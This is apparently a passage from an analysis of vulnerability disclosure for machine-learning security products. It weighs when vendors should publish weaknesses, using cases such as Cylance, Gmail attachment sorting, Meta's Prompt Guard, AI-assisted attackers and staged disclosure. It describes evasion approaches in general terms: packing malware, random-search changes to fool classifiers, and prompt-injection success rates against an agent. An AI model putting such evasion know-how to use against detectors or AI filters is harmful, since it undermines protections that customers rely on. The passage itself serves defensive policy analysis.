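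Customers can still lower attackers' success rate by adding other protections. In Meta's test of its Prompt Guard filter, adding a second check on the agent's actions cut that rate from 7.5% to 1.75%. If every developer added the check, attempts could rise fourfold without increasing the number of successful attacks. If only half did and attackers chose targets at random, attempts could rise by about 60%. Attacks adapted to the check might get past it more often.

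Many customers can't do even this. Shevlane and Dafoe warn that telling users to "decide for themselves" doesn't empower them when they have no good options. A warning may come too late if it arrives after the purchase, as Utica's schools found with their weapons scanners. The timing of a disclosure can therefore matter as much as its content when no patch is coming.

Eric Rescorla argued in 2004 that publishing software flaws wasn't worthwhile, because finding and fixing them did little to improve the quality of the software. His argument is stronger for adversarial examples, because an attacker can generate an almost endless number of them. Publishing one altered picture helps the vendor block that picture and little else. The argument is weaker when a disclosure describes a class of failures, such as a detector's failures on programs that a custom packer has encrypted, because a customer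 can send all such programs to a sandbox even though the vendor can't repair the detector.

### What attackers do to machine learning models

Much of the research on adversarial examples assumes an attacker who calculates gradients, which show how to change an input to fool the model most efficiently. Giovanni Apruzzese and colleagues from universities and industry looked for such attackers in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (2023). They couldn't identify any, according to *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023). *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) still relies on that finding for software that detects network intruders. Outsiders rarely have access to such a model's internals, and they can make simple changes to their traffic without knowing anything about the model.

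This suggests that publishing a gradient-based attack leads to few additional attempts, at least in the short term, because criminals have easier ways to evade the models. For instance, they pack their malware, and a detector can fail on a packed file even if the malware's author knows nothing about gradients. Nasr and colleagues, who attacked the model that sorts Gmail's attachments, also considered an attacker who makes random changes and keeps whichever works best. This search is similar to a gradient-based one but doesn't require gradients.

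Some gradient attacks may also have gone unnoticed, because a detector raises no alarm when it misses a file. An investigator who finds the file later can seldom tell from its contents whether the attacker chose the changes by calculation, by trial and error or by luck. Criminals might turn to more demanding methods once vendors block the simple ones.

CSET judged in 2022 that attacks on machine learning had been less disruptive in the real world than in the laboratory, and that published exploits were more useful as warnings than as tools for attackers. That judgement is four years old. The published accounts of the Cylance, Gmail and Prompt Guard cases are consistent with it, since none describes a criminal using the disclosed method. But such use could have gone unnoticed, because a model raises no alarm about an attack it misses.

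Vendors could better measure the effect of publishing a weakness, because they hold the necessary records. Bilge and Dumitras worked backwards from known malicious files to find attacks that nobody had detected at the time. Cylance could have searched its records in the same way for malware containing features of the trusted video game, and counted the files from before and after Skylight's post of 18 July 2019. Comparing the two counts would have directly estimated how much the post increased use of the bypass.

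### The experiment that Appel proposes

In *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security*, Appel (2025) suggests testing whether security documentation makes models safer. An organisation that builds machine learning systems would require some of its employees to complete a security section for each model. Testers would then attack the documented and undocumented systems in the same ways and compare how often the attacks succeeded. Appel presents this as future work and reports no results.

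The comparison would be worth running, but it would answer only part of the question. Appel expects developers to build safer systems when a form makes them think about security, which would lower b even if the organisation never published the form. The comparison wouldn't measure a, because the organisation decides how many attacks the testers make. It also wouldn't measure the risk that attackers read the security section.

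The experiment would be more informative if the organisation assigned teams to the two groups at random, since teams that volunteer for extra paperwork are probably more careful already. The organisation could also give the security sections to only half of the testers. If those testers succeeded more often against the same systems, the difference would show how much the documents help an attacker.

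To reliably distinguish a success rate of 50% from one of 40%, the experiment would need nearly 400 independent attacks on each group. Repeated attacks on one model aren't independent, so it would also need many models. Measuring *a* would take a different study, such as one that puts similar systems online with and without public documentation and counts the attacks on each.

### Attackers with AI tools

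Secrecy protects customers only until attackers find the weakness themselves, and AI may shorten that time. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported in late November 2026 that cyberattacks using autonomous AI tools had increased noticeably since September. According to UA.News' *UK cyber centre reports sharp rise in AI-driven attacks*, the NCSC warned that attackers can now take just minutes to find weaknesses that might have gone unnoticed for years. Folha de Pernambuco's *Reino Unido registra aumento de ataques cibernéticos orientados por IA desde setembro* adds that the attackers combine security-testing software with cheap open models or illegally resold access to other models.

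The NCSC also stressed that the attackers weren't using new vulnerabilities. They mostly looked for weak passwords and carelessly exposed services. In its annual review of 3 November, the NCSC expects AI to expand existing techniques more than to find new vulnerabilities, according to Boston 25 News' *UK cyber chief says the UK will face AI cyberattacks*. That forecast offers vendors limited reassurance, since the same article describes how AI had just helped to find two critical flaws in a programming language behind about 70% of websites.

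None of this evidence is about malware classifiers or image filters, so applying it to them is an inference. It should apply best where an attacker can automate the attempts. An AI agent with a copy of a malware detector could try many packers and harmless-looking additions, so a vendor that withheld which ones work would add little more than computing time to the attack. The agent is far less useful against a weapons scanner, because a person still has to walk through the scanner on each attempt.

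Faster attackers also make publication riskier. In May 2025 the NCSC said that the time between a vulnerability's disclosure and its exploitation had shrunk to days, and that AI would almost certainly reduce it further. Customers who need weeks to install a second scanner would be exposed for most of that time. AI tools therefore strengthen the case for warning the vendor, and where possible its customers, shortly before the public, even though they make it harder to justify keeping a weakness secret for years.

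Some customers also ignore warnings. techUK's *NCSC Annual Review* reports that most successful attacks in the past year still exploited known vulnerabilities, weak credentials or social engineering. In the harm model, u is often low even when the problem is well known and a remedy is available. A vendor can raise u by changing the product's default settings, for instance to send packed files to a sandbox automatically, which protects customers without requiring them to read anything.

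### Publishing only part of what the vendor knows

A vendor can release only some of its information, or release it in stages. Shevlane and Dafoe list several levels of detail, from basic results through code and trained models to easy-to-use tools, and note that each level benefits different people.

| Approach | What attackers learn | What customers learn | Where it works best |
|---|---|---|---|
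| Conditions and error rates, without the method | Where to look | Enough to compare products and add protection | Attackers already know the general technique |
| A warning now and the method later | Where to look, then how to attack | What to protect, then how to test it | Customers can act during the delay |
| Full results for customers only | Nothing, unless somebody leaks them | Everything the vendor knows | Customers are few and each attempt is risky |

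A vendor that publishes an error rate should state the condition it applies to, as the sample disclosure does for packed files. The condition gives attackers a hint, but they still have to work out the attack themselves. Withholding attack code stops many less skilled attackers, but experts can often rebuild the code from a description. The main drawback of this kind of disclosure is that outsiders can't verify the rate without knowing how the vendor measured it, so an independent tester should confirm it.

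Publishing a weakness can reduce harm if customers have time to protect themselves first. Suppose a secret weakness causes one unit of harm a month, or 12 a year. Publishing the method doubles the number of attempts, and customers need three months to install a protection that cuts the success rate by 60%. If the vendor publishes everything at once, the year's harm is 3 × 2 + 9 × 2 × 0.4 = 13.2 units, more than under secrecy. If the vendor first issues a warning that doesn't help attackers, and publishes the method three months later when customers have installed the protection, harm falls to 3 × 1 + 9 × 2 × 0.4 = 10.2 units.

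On these assumptions, never publishing the method would reduce harm further, to 3 × 1 + 9 × 0.4 = 6.6 units. Any reason to publish it eventually must come from benefits that the example omits. Publishing lets customers check a warning they might otherwise not believe and test whether their new protection works. It also lets competitors find out whether their products have the same problem. These benefits are substantial if many products share the weakness, but small if it is a quirk of one model.

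Disclosing a weakness only to customers avoids the rise in attempts for as long as the weakness stays secret, which depends mostly on how many people know about it. If each customer has a 0.1% chance of leaking the document in a year, the chance of at least one leak is about 2% with 20 customers and 63% with 1,000. Attackers can also become customers, which is easy when the product is antivirus software and harder when it is a weapons scanner that costs schools millions of dollars. Even the private test report on Evolv's scanner became public. A vendor with thousands of customers should therefore write even a confidential disclosure assuming that attackers will eventually read it.
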